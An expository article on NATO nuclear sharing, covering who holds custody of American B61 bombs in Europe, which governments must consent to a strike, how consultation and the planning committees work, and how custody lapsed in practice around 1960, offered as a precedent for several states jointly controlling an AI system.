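# NATO nuclear sharing and the joint control of AI by several states

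## What NATO nuclear sharing is

Under NATO nuclear sharing, the United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and several allied air forces keep aircraft and crews ready to drop them. The arrangement developed in the 1950s, a few years after the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of North American and European states, was founded. It continues today on a much smaller scale. Because one government owns the bomb and another owns the aircraft, a strike that uses both needs the consent of both governments. This makes sharing a precedent worth studying for states that might one day want joint control of a powerful AI system.

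The United States owns the B61-12 nuclear bombs stored at Kleine Brogel, an air base in north-eastern Belgium. Each is a guided bomb with a yield of up to about 50 kilotons, kept in a vault under the floor of an aircraft shelter. According to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) at the Federation of American Scientists, an American unit, the 701st Munitions Support Squadron, guards and maintains the bombs and would hand them to the Belgian air force if ordered to. (Their regular column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is the standard public account of these weapons.) The United States also holds the codes that unlock the bombs. The F-16s that would carry them belong to Belgium, and the pilots are Belgian officers who take orders from Brussels.

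Custody means possession of a weapon together with the legal and physical power to deny others access to it. At Kleine Brogel the Americans have custody, although the vault is on a Belgian base. In the early years of sharing, formal custody did not always mean custody in practice. Release is the authorised order that lets the custodians hand over the bomb and unlock it for use. Only the American president can authorise release, regardless of any prior consultation with allies.

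As Betts (2025) uses the terms, positive control is the assurance that a capability can be used when its controller decides to use it, and negative control is the assurance that nobody can use it without the controller's consent. The terms reflect what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls "always" and "never": a nuclear weapon should always work when legitimate leaders order its use, and never otherwise. These aims conflict, because every lock or signature added to prevent unauthorized use can also fail when the order is genuine. American officials use "positive control" more loosely. Kristensen and colleagues explain the Pentagon's term "surety" as keeping weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", where positive control seems to include protection against misuse as well.

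The arrangement for the bomb in the vault gives the United States more control than Belgium. The United States has negative control over the bomb, because Belgium cannot use it without an American release. Belgium has negative control only over the flight of its own aircraft. It could refuse to send the F-16, but the United States could still take the bomb away and load it on an American aircraft somewhere else. Neither government has positive control over a strike by a Belgian aircraft with an American bomb, since either can withhold its part. The aircraft and the bomb together are therefore under split custody, which means that different governments hold parts of one capability and none can use it without the other's part. The bomb alone is not under split custody, because the United States can use it without Belgium.

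### Why sharing began

According to NATO, the first American theatre nuclear weapons, built for use within a regional war rather than for long-range strikes, reached Europe in September 1954. Allied governments feared that the United States would abandon them. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Europeans asked whether Washington would risk those cities to defend Berlin. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, returns to that worry in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which a Bulgarian news site summarised as *Сделката за ядрените оръжия, която може да спаси НАТО* ("The nuclear weapons deal that could save NATO"). Allied governments also feared that the United States might start or widen a war in which nuclear weapons fell on European soil and Europeans had no say. Helping to deliver the bombs partly eased both fears. American weapons and troops on an ally's territory made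 it harder for Washington to stay out of a war, and an ally that supplied the pilot could at least refuse that flight.

The United States wanted to discourage its allies from building their own nuclear arsenals. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made this more urgent, and that December the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, accepted an American plan for nuclear stockpiles in Europe, which Kristensen and colleagues call NATO's first formal nuclear arrangement. The United States would keep custody of the warheads, which would be stored separately from aircraft and missiles until it released them. According to Daalder, a wider bargain took shape over the following decade, in which most European states gave up the idea of national weapons in exchange for a larger voice in American nuclear strategy through the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee the alliance set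 up in 1966. A NATO factsheet from February 2022 still lists preventing proliferation in Europe among the purposes of sharing. It is hard to tell how much of the allies' restraint came from sharing itself and how much from the American guarantee as a whole. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that France was among the countries that received American weapons, yet France still built its own bomb.

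### The agreements with host nations

Each ally has written agreements with the United States, most of them with secret details. Kristensen and colleagues describe three layers. An Atomic Cooperation Agreement, such as the American–British Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, allows the two governments to exchange nuclear information. An Atomic Stockpile Agreement covers how the weapons enter the country, who stores them, who has custody, who provides security and how release works. Below it, a Service-Level Agreement between the two countries' armed services sets out the procedures in detail. These technical agreements are highly classified, but some of their code names are public. Belgium's is Pine Cone, Germany's is Toolchest, Italy's is Stone Ax and the Dutch one is Toy Chest.

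These sharing arrangements are all bilateral. The custody arrangement at Kleine Brogel is between the United States and Belgium, and the one at Büchel is between the United States and Germany. NATO as an organisation supplies planning, exercises, money for the bases and a forum for consultation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (2021) that the alliance declares itself nuclear but owns no nuclear weapons.

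### The deployment in late 2026

Official figures are few. NATO's page on its nuclear policy, updated in May 2026, confirms that American weapons are in Europe under the "absolute control and custody" of the United States and that allies contribute dual-capable aircraft, meaning fighters certified to carry conventional or nuclear weapons. It doesn't give the number of bombs or list the host nations, meaning the allies on whose territory the bombs are kept. According to the 2022 factsheet, seven allies contribute such aircraft, including the United States itself, as well as Greece and Türkiye, which have only a reserve role. In January 2025, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency said that the new B61-12 bombs were "fully forward deployed", but didn't give a number.

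The rest comes from outside estimates. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate that about 100 B61-12 bombs are at six bases in five countries. The table's breakdown by base comes from their 2025 survey, *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*.

| Base | Host nation | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16; first F-35As due in 2027 |
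| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35A, since June 2024 |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German Tornado; first F-35As due in 2027 |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornado; F-35A to follow |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | American F-16 |
| Incirlik | Türkiye | 20–30 | American aircraft flown in; Turkish F-16 in reserve |

The ranges add up to between 80 and 120, so "about 100" is the midpoint. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives the same total, though it already lists Belgian and Italian F-35s among the delivery aircraft. The vaults could hold many more bombs. Kleine Brogel has 11 vaults that can hold four bombs each, or 44 in all, but each vault normally holds one or two.

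The researchers base these numbers on government documents, budget requests, press reports and commercial satellite images, which they check where they can in private conversations with officials. They estimated that the whole American stockpile stood at 3,708 warheads in September 2023, very close to the 3,748 that the American government disclosed in 2024. But no government has published a figure for Europe against which to check the estimate of 100. The evidence for the bases is stronger, because fences, shelters and loading pads are visible from above. A Pentagon budget document for fiscal 2023 also mentioned upgrades at storage sites in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Türkiye and Britain. The next year's version dropped Britain after Kristensen and colleagues had drawn attention to it.

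It is uncertain whether Britain hosts American nuclear bombs. RAF Lakenheath, an American-run air base in eastern England, lost its nuclear weapons in about 2007 and has since been upgraded for a new nuclear mission. Flight patterns in 2025 suggested that bombs had been delivered there. Kristensen and colleagues think this is possible but note that the necessary buildings were unfinished. They would expect any bombs there to number about 20, which would bring the European total to around 120. The evidence is not yet strong enough to count Britain as a sixth host nation, as some news reports did in 2026.

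The size of the American presence at a base depends on who flies the aircraft. Where an allied air force has the nuclear role, a small American munitions support squadron keeps custody of the bombs on the ally's base, as the 701st does at Kleine Brogel and the 704th does at Ghedi. Aviano has an entire American fighter wing, including two squadrons that would carry the bombs.

The current deployment is what remains of a much larger one. At the peak in 1971, the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, including ground-launched and naval weapons as well as bombs. From 1991 onwards it withdrew all but about 700 bombs, and it had 480 left by 2000 and about 180 around 2007. NATO itself says only that it has cut its land-based stockpile by over 90 per cent since the height of the Cold War.

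### Sharing, stationing and national forces

NATO's factsheet says that the allies share a mission and the political responsibility for it, and that this "is not the sharing of nuclear weapons", though the word "sharing" leads many people to think that the United States gives bombs away. Kristensen and colleagues use the word in a stricter sense, to mean letting a country without nuclear weapons operate aircraft or launchers that would deliver a nuclear power's weapons in wartime.

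Stationing is different from sharing, and Italy has both. At Ghedi, an Italian pilot would fly an American bomb in an Italian aircraft. At Aviano, the bomb, aircraft and pilot are all American. Italy could object to the use of its territory from Aviano, and the objection might carry great political weight, but the Americans already have every part of the weapon system there. Incirlik is also closer to stationing. Türkiye does not let the United States base its fighters there permanently, so in a crisis the Americans would have to fly aircraft in to collect the bombs or ship the bombs out. Russia's arrangement with Belarus looks more like sharing, because Russia has supplied missile launchers that can fire nuclear warheads. Kristensen and colleagues believe Russia would keep control of the warheads, though it was unclear in late 2025 whether any had arrived.

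Most allies take part less directly, and their role gives them no share in the weapons. Some provide conventional fighters to support a nuclear strike. NATO rehearses the mission each autumn in an exercise called Steadfast Noon, which involved 71 aircraft from 14 countries in 2025.

British and French nuclear forces are not part of nuclear sharing. Each country owns its warheads and decides for itself whether to use them. Britain has assigned its missile submarines to the defence of NATO since 1962 and is a member of the Nuclear Planning Group. France is not a member and keeps its nuclear forces out of the alliance's military command.

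Britain nevertheless plans to join the sharing arrangement too. In June 2025 its government announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35As, the version of the fighter that can carry the B61-12, and fly them from RAF Marham as part of NATO's nuclear mission. The plan still stood when Kristensen and colleagues reviewed it in early 2026, with the aircraft due at Marham from the mid-2030s. Britain gave up its own air-delivered nuclear bombs after the Cold War, so the new aircraft would presumably carry American ones. The prime minister can order a submarine to fire British warheads without anyone else's approval, but would need the US president to release an American bomb before a Marham pilot could drop it.

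### Talks on adding countries

For years NATO officials said they saw no need for bombs in new places. Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, said so in 2021, and the alliance's nuclear policy chief repeated it in 2023. But in early June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that American officials were open to placing dual-capable aircraft in more countries, and that Poland and some of the Baltic states were interested. Tastan Sevinc (2026) notes in *US weighs expanding nuclear-sharing arrangements in Europe*, a summary of the report, that the talks were confidential and might change nothing. In *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*, Höller (2026) cites an unnamed source who said an agreement was "not imminent".

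Poland and Lithuania confirmed within days that they were in discussions. Poland denied that it planned to host the weapons, according to ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026). In the same report, Artur Kacprzyk, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, suggests a compromise he calls "nuclear sharing light". Polish aircraft would be certified to carry American bombs stored further west. These aircraft would serve as a reserve in case German or Dutch aircraft were lost. If the bombs were in Germany, Polish crews would collect American weapons on German soil, so the German government would also have a practical stake in the strike.

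NATO's nuclear politics have changed faster than its deployments. On 17 June Finland's parliament lifted the country's ban on nuclear weapons. The next day the Nuclear Planning Group issued its first statement since 2007, promising to modernise and adapt NATO's nuclear forces, and the American defence secretary announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (Flatoff, 2026) reports all three events. In July Mark Rutte, the current secretary general, declined to rule out more American weapons in Europe in an interview relayed by Mediafax.

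By October there was still no agreement to put nuclear bombs in any Baltic state. Lithuania's constitution still forbids them. Its parliament has approved a repeal of the ban at first reading and will vote again on 12 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Will There Be Nuclear Weapons Near Russia's Borders?*, but deployment would require a later decision. Latvia's president has said that his country could accept the weapons if the alliance judged it necessary, but that nobody is negotiating about it. Several of these governments are also talking to France, which in March offered to send parts of its nuclear forces to allied territory for limited periods, separately from NATO sharing. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said in an interview this autumn that his country wants to join American nuclear sharing while it develops cooperation with Paris. *Полша настоява да влезе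 в ядрената програма на САЩ* ("Poland insists on joining the US nuclear programme"), a Bulgarian report of the interview, gives no date for a decision.

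## Which government can order, allow or stop a strike

A country that joins nuclear sharing has a role in a release procedure whose details are mostly in secret bilateral agreements. Declassified papers, most of them from before the mid-1980s, describe how a request would reach the American president and what the allies would be told along the way. Much less public evidence covers what would then happen at the air base, so some of the later steps below are inferences from who holds the bomb, the codes and the aircraft.

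### From the request to take-off

The request would probably come from NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), traditionally an American general who also commands American forces in Europe. General Bernard Rogers described the procedure to the US Senate in 1982, when he held the post. He would first send an early notification to get political leaders thinking about giving permission, then warn them that a request was coming. The request itself would go at the same time to NATO headquarters, the defence ministers of all the members, and the American and British governments. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022), a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, quotes this testimony and adds details from exercises. Officers called the warnings Whiskey messages and the requests Romeo messages. In a 1968 exercise, staff officers practised writing requests that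 made the battle look desperate enough for their leaders to agree.

According to a British government paper from 1983, the request would then go to every member government and the North Atlantic Council. They would send their views to the American and British governments "if time permitted", and those two governments would report their decision to the commander, the allies and the Council. Meanwhile, the British prime minister would talk directly to the US president and the West German chancellor. A US Senate report from 1985 describes nearly the same procedure, except that the request would reach governments through either the Council or the Defence Planning Committee, where the allies met without France.

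NATO rehearsed this stage in 1975 in the exercise WINTEX-75. SACEUR and his naval counterpart in the Atlantic sent a few warnings and requests to the Defence Planning Committee. The alliance's senior military advisers commented on them, the committee discussed them, and the secretary general passed the committee's views to the nuclear powers. In London, a mock cabinet sent instructions to the British ambassador. American officials worried about how long the messages took to arrive. Michaels points out that stand-ins usually played the political leaders in such exercises, which limits what we can learn from the exercises about a real decision.

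The American president makes the decision, or the British prime minister if the weapon is British. Kamp (2025) writes in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO* that neither leader wanted to share this power with the other allies. The sequence up to this point is well documented, though the documents are about forty years old.

The president's order would next have to reach the American squadron guarding the bombs. In 1962 General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that the president would release the weapons to SACEUR, acting in his other role as the American commander in Europe, for use by American and allied forces. Today the order presumably travels down an American chain of command, because the custodians are an American unit. It must also carry some proof that it is genuine, or a forged message could release a bomb.

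The custodians would then hand over the bomb and unlock it. Some evidence of the hand-over comes from Simon Lunn, a former head of plans and policy on NATO's international staff. In his chapters of *Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear Posture*, by Andreasen, Williams and colleagues (2018), he notes that Cold War exercises went as far as practising a release from American to NATO command and custody. Unlocking can come later. According to *Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025), the United States could distribute bombs to allied aircraft in an alert and still control whether they would detonate, because it controls the coded locks. A Belgian crew might therefore have a bomb under its aircraft while the American president was still deciding whether to unlock it.

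The host nation's government also has to agree to the use of its dual-capable aircraft, according to Lunn, but he doesn't say when it would do so. It would probably agree during consultation, since there is little point in handing a bomb to a crew that may not fly, and then confirm its decision by ordering its squadron to take off. Because their aircraft would fight under SACEUR's command, some European governments feared in the late 1950s that their units might use nuclear weapons on his instructions without national approval. In 1967 West Germany proposed that its government should have to confirm any selective nuclear use by German forces.

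In 2018 Lunn reported that the host countries' aircraft needed at least 30 days to become ready for a nuclear mission, partly because their air forces were using them for conventional operations. NATO now says only that the aircraft are available "at various levels of readiness". If preparations still take weeks, a host government would have many chances to refuse before take-off.

In Steadfast Noon, crews practise flying without live weapons. For a long time NATO did not practise the step from conventional war to nuclear release. Officials told Lunn that exercises after the Cold War left out this step because it would scare the public. At their 2023 summit in Vilnius, the allies promised more exercises that simulate the nuclear side of a crisis.

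### The consents each route needs

The governments that have to agree depend on how the weapon would reach its target.

| Route | American consent | Allied consent | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb on an allied aircraft | The president must release the bomb | The ally must let its aircraft and crew fly | Either government can stop the flight |
| American bomb on an American aircraft at a host's base | The president must release the bomb | Depends on the bilateral agreement, which may be secret | The host may be able to deny the base, but the aircraft could fly from elsewhere |
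| American submarine missile | The president must order the launch | None, with a possible exception in British waters | Allies cannot stop the launch |
| Non-nuclear ally acting alone with a shared bomb | The president must release the bomb | The ally is willing | The United States can stop the strike |

If Belgium refused, it would therefore ground only its own F-16s. Betts concludes that sharing does not enable an ally to use the weapons if the United States breaks its promise to defend it, or to stop the United States from escalating against the ally's wishes.

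The consent requirement is least clear for American aircraft at a host country's base. The best-documented American promise is to Britain. According to an American memorandum of 1961, the president and the prime minister would speak personally and decide jointly before American nuclear weapons were used from British bases. In 1965 President Johnson and Prime Minister Harold Wilson extended the understanding to NATO-assigned forces in British territorial waters. It could therefore cover an American missile submarine off the Scottish coast, but American officials noted that it did not cover the same forces elsewhere. There was also some doubt about whether the promise would hold in an emergency. President Eisenhower had said that he could not wholly disregard British views in a war that began in the normal way, but that the United States would have to act at once after an attack like Pearl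 Harbor.

In the late 1950s, when American Jupiter missiles were due to arrive in Italy, the Italian government asked for the right to authorise their use, and later for the same right over every American nuclear weapon in the country. American diplomats offered a vague formula about following NATO procedures, but this did not satisfy the Italians, and the United States gave way. Michaels traces the resulting "consent" agreements to papers that the American embassy in Rome sent home in January 1962. Nobody outside the two governments can check whether those terms still apply. If they did, the American bombs at Aviano could not be used without Italian consent, even though Italy supplies neither the aircraft nor the crew.

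Geography can also give a host a practical veto that is not in any agreement. The American cruise missiles that arrived in Europe in the 1980s were supposed to be launched from designated areas outside their bases, which required help from the national authorities. The 1985 Senate report called this an effective potential veto. The veto was imperfect because the missiles could technically be launched from inside the bases too.

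Allies have had less success seeking a veto over where the weapons explode. In 1960 Norway wanted a rule requiring its government's approval before NATO used nuclear weapons against targets on Norwegian territory. General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, replied that commanders would obtain approval "to the maximum practicable extent". In 1971 Britain promised to consult the West German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but the text stated that the prime minister did not need the chancellor's agreement.

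### Whether NATO must also approve

The table has no column for NATO as an organisation, and public accounts differ on whether NATO must approve a nuclear strike. NATO wrote in its 2022 factsheet that a nuclear mission needs "explicit political approval" from the Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Lunn writes that the decision rests with the president or the prime minister. He expects them to consult all the allies closely, probably through the North Atlantic Council, but adds that they would not be required to.

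Taken literally, the factsheet would give every NATO ally except France a veto. They all belong to the Nuclear Planning Group, which decides by consensus, as Mattelaer explains in *Nuclear Sharing and NATO as a 'Nuclear Alliance'*. Any of its 31 members could therefore block the use of an American bomb on a Belgian aircraft, and the British prime minister could do so even if the British minister in the group had agreed. The United States is unlikely to have accepted this after refusing much weaker constraints for decades. The current version of NATO's nuclear policy page, from May 2026, no longer uses the factsheet's wording and describes the group as the forum for consultation and decision-making "in peacetime, crisis and conflict".

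The two accounts are compatible if the factsheet describes how the allies intend to authorise a mission in NATO's name, while Lunn describes what binds the president. A NATO mission would involve an ally's aircraft and probably other allies' escorts and tankers, so seeking everyone's approval makes sense. On this reading, the American and British leaders each authorise the use of their own country's weapons, and the president could still order an American strike if the group did not agree.

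If NATO meant that the president legally needs the group's approval, its account conflicts with Lunn's, and the evidence favours Lunn. The 1985 Senate report concluded that consultation was not mandatory and that the chain of command did not require it before release. Michaels found that the group dealt with peacetime policy and that other NATO bodies would handle a wartime request. The allies may have changed the rules since then, and NATO's reference to "crisis and conflict" suggests a larger role for the group today. The group's approval could also matter a good deal without being legally necessary, because a Belgian government would find it harder to send its aircraft if most of its allies objected.

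### The consultation rules

Consultation here means hearing allies' views before a decision, without necessarily giving them a veto. American leaders have promised it since the 1950s, always with an exception for emergencies. In April 1954 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the North Atlantic Council that the United States would consult its allies, but that in some cases there would be no time to do so. An American defence paper of 1958 warned against giving the impression that the Council, or any single ally, could veto the use of nuclear weapons.

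By the early 1960s even senior officers disagreed about who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. General Adolf Heusinger, the head of the West German armed forces, believed that SACEUR needed the Council's unanimous approval. Others thought that American commanders already had permission to use nuclear weapons if attacked. In April 1962 Dirk Stikker, the secretary general, submitted a report on defence policy that focused largely on the control and sharing of nuclear forces, according to NATO's history of the Nuclear Planning Group. He suggested weighted voting or a decision by a small group of states, but the United States rejected both.

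What emerged was a set of guidelines without a voting rule. Ministers met in Athens from 4 to 6 May 1962, and the communiqué from NATO (1962) lists procedures on the role of nuclear weapons among the subjects. The Athens Guidelines, as they became known, tied consultation to the kind of attack:

- If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the opportunity to consult would be "extremely limited".
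- If it launched a large conventional attack, the allies anticipated that consultation would take place.
- If it launched a smaller attack that conventional forces could not hold, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

All of this applied only "time and circumstance permitting", in Lunn's wording, so the promise to the allies was firmest when a nuclear response was least urgent.

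The guidelines did not settle how the Council would reach a view or what would happen if it disagreed with the president. Norstad thought the Council would decide on use after the president had released the weapons. Taylor, too, distinguished release from a decision on use, and noted that nobody had defined the procedure. During a 1966 exercise, General Lyman Lemnitzer, Norstad's successor, was asked what he did with requests for selective nuclear strikes. He answered that he put them on the secretary general's desk and that the secretary general handled them from there.

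This vagueness became more awkward after NATO adopted a strategy called flexible response in 1967. The allies would now try to stop an attack with conventional forces and, if that failed, escalate deliberately, perhaps starting with a few nuclear strikes. That could leave time for consultation, and the allies wanted to know how it would work. In 1968 Secretary General Manlio Brosio sent members a questionnaire about who could start consultation, whether it should produce a common judgment and who would make the final decision. The United States chose not to answer.

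Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, told Brosio in February 1969 that detailed procedures might paralyse the alliance and tempt the Soviet Union to test it. Canadian and British representatives had gone further and proposed giving NATO's Council or Defence Planning Committee a veto after the president had released the weapons. American officials objected that an enemy could then block a nuclear response by cutting off a single committee. This objection reflects more than a great power's reluctance to share authority, because any body whose consent is required becomes a target for an enemy who wants to prevent the action, and a communications failure could have the same effect as a refusal.

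The allies agreed on what they should discuss rather than on a veto. The Provisional Political Guidelines of November 1969 set out criteria for ministers to consider before the first use of nuclear weapons, including the targets, the area, the political objectives and the collateral damage. The guidelines left open what NATO would do if the enemy kept fighting. According to Kamp, the allies did not agree on an answer until the mid-1980s. The General Political Guidelines of 1986 also covered further strikes. They mostly reflected the European view that nuclear weapons should send a political signal, while the American military had preferred to use them in large numbers to fight the war. The allies also established consultation procedures at that time.

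None of these documents gave the allies the right to decide collectively. Donald Rumsfeld, representing the United States at a NATO meeting in May 1974, said that the aim of consultation was not to develop a collective view.

It is unclear how much of this guidance survives. One NATO official told Lunn that the 1969 procedures had been "largely forgotten" since the Cold War, and Lunn could not establish whether anyone had updated the 1986 guidelines. Kamp argues that NATO now has no agreed nuclear strategy, meaning shared criteria for using nuclear weapons and rules for consultation. NATO says it updated its nuclear policy in 2024, but its public summary contains no such rules. Kamp may be right, or the rules may be secret.

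### The Nuclear Planning Group and the High Level Group

In peacetime, the allies discuss nuclear policy mainly through two committees. Seven defence ministers attended the first meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. According to NATO, the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other eligible countries took one-year turns in the remaining three. The group is now open to every ally. Ministers discuss the location and safety of the weapons, planning and exercises for their use, and related arms control. A staff group of officials from the national delegations meets weekly to prepare this work, traditionally under an American director.

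Ministers met in the Nuclear Planning Group twice a year during the Cold War and much less often afterwards. In 2018 Lunn reported that NATO ambassadors had apparently not met formally as the group for 15 years. National officials' knowledge was also uneven, since many of them had several other subjects to cover.

The High Level Group dates from 1977, when American officials had become concerned that senior people in allied capitals were paying too little attention to nuclear issues. One said they wanted "the people who write the instructions, not those who read them". The United States chairs the group and largely determines how often it meets. It uses the meetings to brief senior officials from the capitals on subjects such as the development of the B61 bomb or its assessment of Russian forces. The group's reports normally go to defence ministers without passing through the North Atlantic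 Council, and some officials think the group also bypasses the Nuclear Planning Group.

Allies in the High Level Group can learn about American plans and object before they are final. But the American chair has much of the control over what the group discusses, and Lunn asks whether the group sometimes tells the United States what it wants to hear. Allies may also make important compromises outside the group. The United States, Britain, France and Germany usually meet informally before major NATO meetings, and other members often resent finding that the four have already agreed. France belongs to neither nuclear committee, but it takes part in these talks and would probably join the Council's discussions in a crisis.

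### Whether consent buys influence

An ally's power to refuse its aircraft is narrow, but it might be able to trade its cooperation for a say in American policy. Mattelaer argues that allies gain more control over the alliance's policy when they take on part of the nuclear burden and risk. The way officials describe the committees gives this some support. According to Lunn, they recognise an informal hierarchy, with the United States and Britain at the top, the four European allies with an active nuclear role next, together with Greece and Türkiye, and the remaining members below. But members that host no bombs also have seats, and Lunn expects that the consultations would continue even if the United States withdrew its bombs from Europe.

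Cold War targeting is better evidence that allies could change plans. Until the mid-1960s only the United States and Britain chose targets. American planners preferred to strike eastern Europe, and even NATO territory, and to avoid Soviet territory for as long as possible so that the Soviet Union would not retaliate against the United States. European governments wanted strikes on the Soviet Union because they feared that the two superpowers would fight a nuclear war in Europe and escape largely unharmed. Kamp writes that the United States gradually responded to these concerns and agreed to discuss targets regularly with all its partners except France. Together with the 1986 guidelines, this suggests that the allies had a real effect on NATO's plans.

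A dispute with West Germany shows what an ally could gain and the limits of those gains. In April 1967 the West German government insisted that host countries have "special influence" over decisions on nuclear use. It also asked the United States for immediate notice of any request to use nuclear weapons on or from German soil, and for joint consultations before their release. A year later NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the country whose territory the weapons would be used on or from, the country providing the warheads, and the country providing or crewing the means of delivery.

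West Germany had asked for influence and obtained a formula that recognised its role but gave it no formal veto. It later sought reassurance from President Nixon that it would have a chance to influence the decision to release nuclear weapons. German officials were also unsure how much they wanted to restrain nuclear use. If NATO waited too long, the fighting and the nuclear strikes would devastate more of Germany, and officials thought deterrence would be less credible if several states could block a strike. Michaels concludes that leaving the decision concentrated in Washington had advantages for West Germany.

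The formula supports Mattelaer's argument, because supplying aircraft and crews was one way to qualify for special weight. But it does not prove that delivery mattered most. West Germany was also the probable battlefield, and its government would have had a strong claim to be heard even without a nuclear-capable air force.

Betts does not count this kind of influence as real sharing. He reserves that term for the late 1950s, when some allied forces had enough physical access to American bombs to use them without permission. The United States tightened its control in the 1960s and has since been able to revoke the allies' role in a crisis, and he considers sharing mainly a symbol of solidarity. By that measure, the West Germans gained very little in 1968. But Betts is asking who could use or stop the weapons in a war, while Kamp and Mattelaer mostly discuss policy before one. An ally that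 changes the target list in peacetime affects the options a president will have later, even if it has no say in which one he chooses.

Many allies do not try to use the influence they have. Lunn found that their participation was mostly passive, and one official described the newer members as "concerned spectators" who wanted information and reassurance. When American officials asked the allies after the Cold War what they wanted, the reply was often "Tell us what we need". Lunn relied partly on private conversations and wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the committees may be more active now. But some of the reasons for the passivity are old. In the 1950s Danish officials worried that if the public knew Denmark could influence nuclear decisions, there would be strong political pressure to oppose any use of nuclear weapons. A government can stay silent in a committee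 to avoid responsibility for a policy that its voters dislike.

Allies have had some of their largest effects by hesitating over a deployment. In 1977 and 1978 the United States planned to deploy a new warhead in Europe with more radiation and less blast. The press described it as a bomb that killed people and left buildings standing. American officials had briefed the North Atlantic Council several times, but European leaders had not foreseen how strongly the public might react. When they would not promise to accept the warhead, President Carter cancelled it. No ally achieved as much through the consultation guidelines, although Lunn attributes the cancellation to last-minute wavering rather than a deliberate use of allied power.

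National parliaments have found it harder to withdraw consent to an existing nuclear role. In November 2013, the Dutch parliament approved the purchase of F-35As to replace the F-16 and passed a motion that the new aircraft should not have a nuclear mission. The government replied that the mission was part of a wider NATO posture and that it would try to create conditions in Europe in which the aircraft no longer needed a nuclear role. The Dutch F-35As took over that role anyway.

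## Custody in law and custody in fact

The American veto over a shared bomb works only if Americans have actual custody of the bomb. In the late 1950s their custody was often only nominal, although American law required more.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. The powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the nuclear programme, read the Act as requiring American custody and control in every situation short of actual hostilities. In 1958 Congress amended the Act to allow closer cooperation with allies, but the committee understood that Americans would still guard each warhead, or at least its nuclear component, and keep it separate from the aircraft or missile meant to carry it.

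NATO's stockpile plan of December 1957 seemed to meet this standard because it stored warheads separately. According to Kristensen and colleagues, at least one American custodian had to be with a weapon at all times. But the custodian's duties extended to weapons already loaded on aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with separate storage. The host nation was responsible for the weapons' security, so the custodian could be a single American on a base guarded by foreign soldiers.

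Military planning made it difficult to keep the weapons separate from allied aircraft. President Eisenhower assumed in his strategy that nuclear weapons would be used promptly and in large numbers, and the United States allocated hundreds of them to allied air forces. If a bomb was in a separate store, the crew had to wait for it to be fetched and loaded, and a surprise attack could destroy the aircraft in the meantime. Allied squadrons therefore kept some aircraft on "quick reaction alert", with the weapons already aboard.

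The administration reconciled this with the law by separating official custody from physical possession. A bomb could hang under a German aircraft, with a German pilot in the cockpit, and still officially be in American custody. Betts calls this a legalistic stretching of the concept. The stretching was partly deliberate, because Eisenhower wanted the Europeans eventually to take over the main burden of their own defence and was willing to let American custody shrink to "titular possession only".

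Congress objected when the administration tried to extend the practice to Britain by putting the Genie, an American nuclear rocket for shooting down bombers, on British Lightning fighters. The plan would have put American warheads on weapons under British operational control before any war had begun. The State Department's legal adviser defended it in January 1960. On 2 February Livingston Merchant, a senior official in the department, told the committee in a closed session that Britain was responsible for all its own air defence, including the protection of American forces there. He blurred the difference between actual hostilities and readiness for a surprise attack. The committee opposed the plan so strongly that the administration did not pursue it further.

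According to Ramey's *The JCAE and the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, a New York newspaper published a well-informed story about the closed session the next morning, and Eisenhower discussed the custody problem publicly a few hours later. The committee wanted him to propose a change in the law to settle the matter, but his administration refused. In December 1960 the State Department explained that a bill on "joint possession" would limit American freedom of action. Such a bill would also have let Congress vote against a practice already under way.

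### What the inspectors found

In November and December 1960 five members of the committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see the weapons. The acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for making the weapons, went with them. Consultants from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore helped write and check the report.

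At one airfield they found German aircraft on ordinary peacetime alert with nuclear weapons aboard and German pilots in the cockpits. The only American restraint was one enlisted man for each aircraft or pair of aircraft, and his instructions for stopping an unauthorised take-off were unclear or impractical. A lone guard has few good options once a jet starts to taxi, because shooting at it means shooting at a nuclear-armed aircraft.

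An earlier warning came in 1959, when a congressman visiting Britain found one British officer holding both keys to a Thor missile that was supposed to require a British and an American officer. The US Defense Department seemed indifferent when it learned of this.

The inspectors worried about three kinds of seizure. A "psychotic" member of the host country's forces might take a weapon on his own. A group of officers might take weapons during what the inspectors called a "colonels revolution". Or the host government might take them all in a period of extreme tension. A few more American guards could probably deal with a disturbed pilot, but they would be much less useful against a government whose own troops protected the base.

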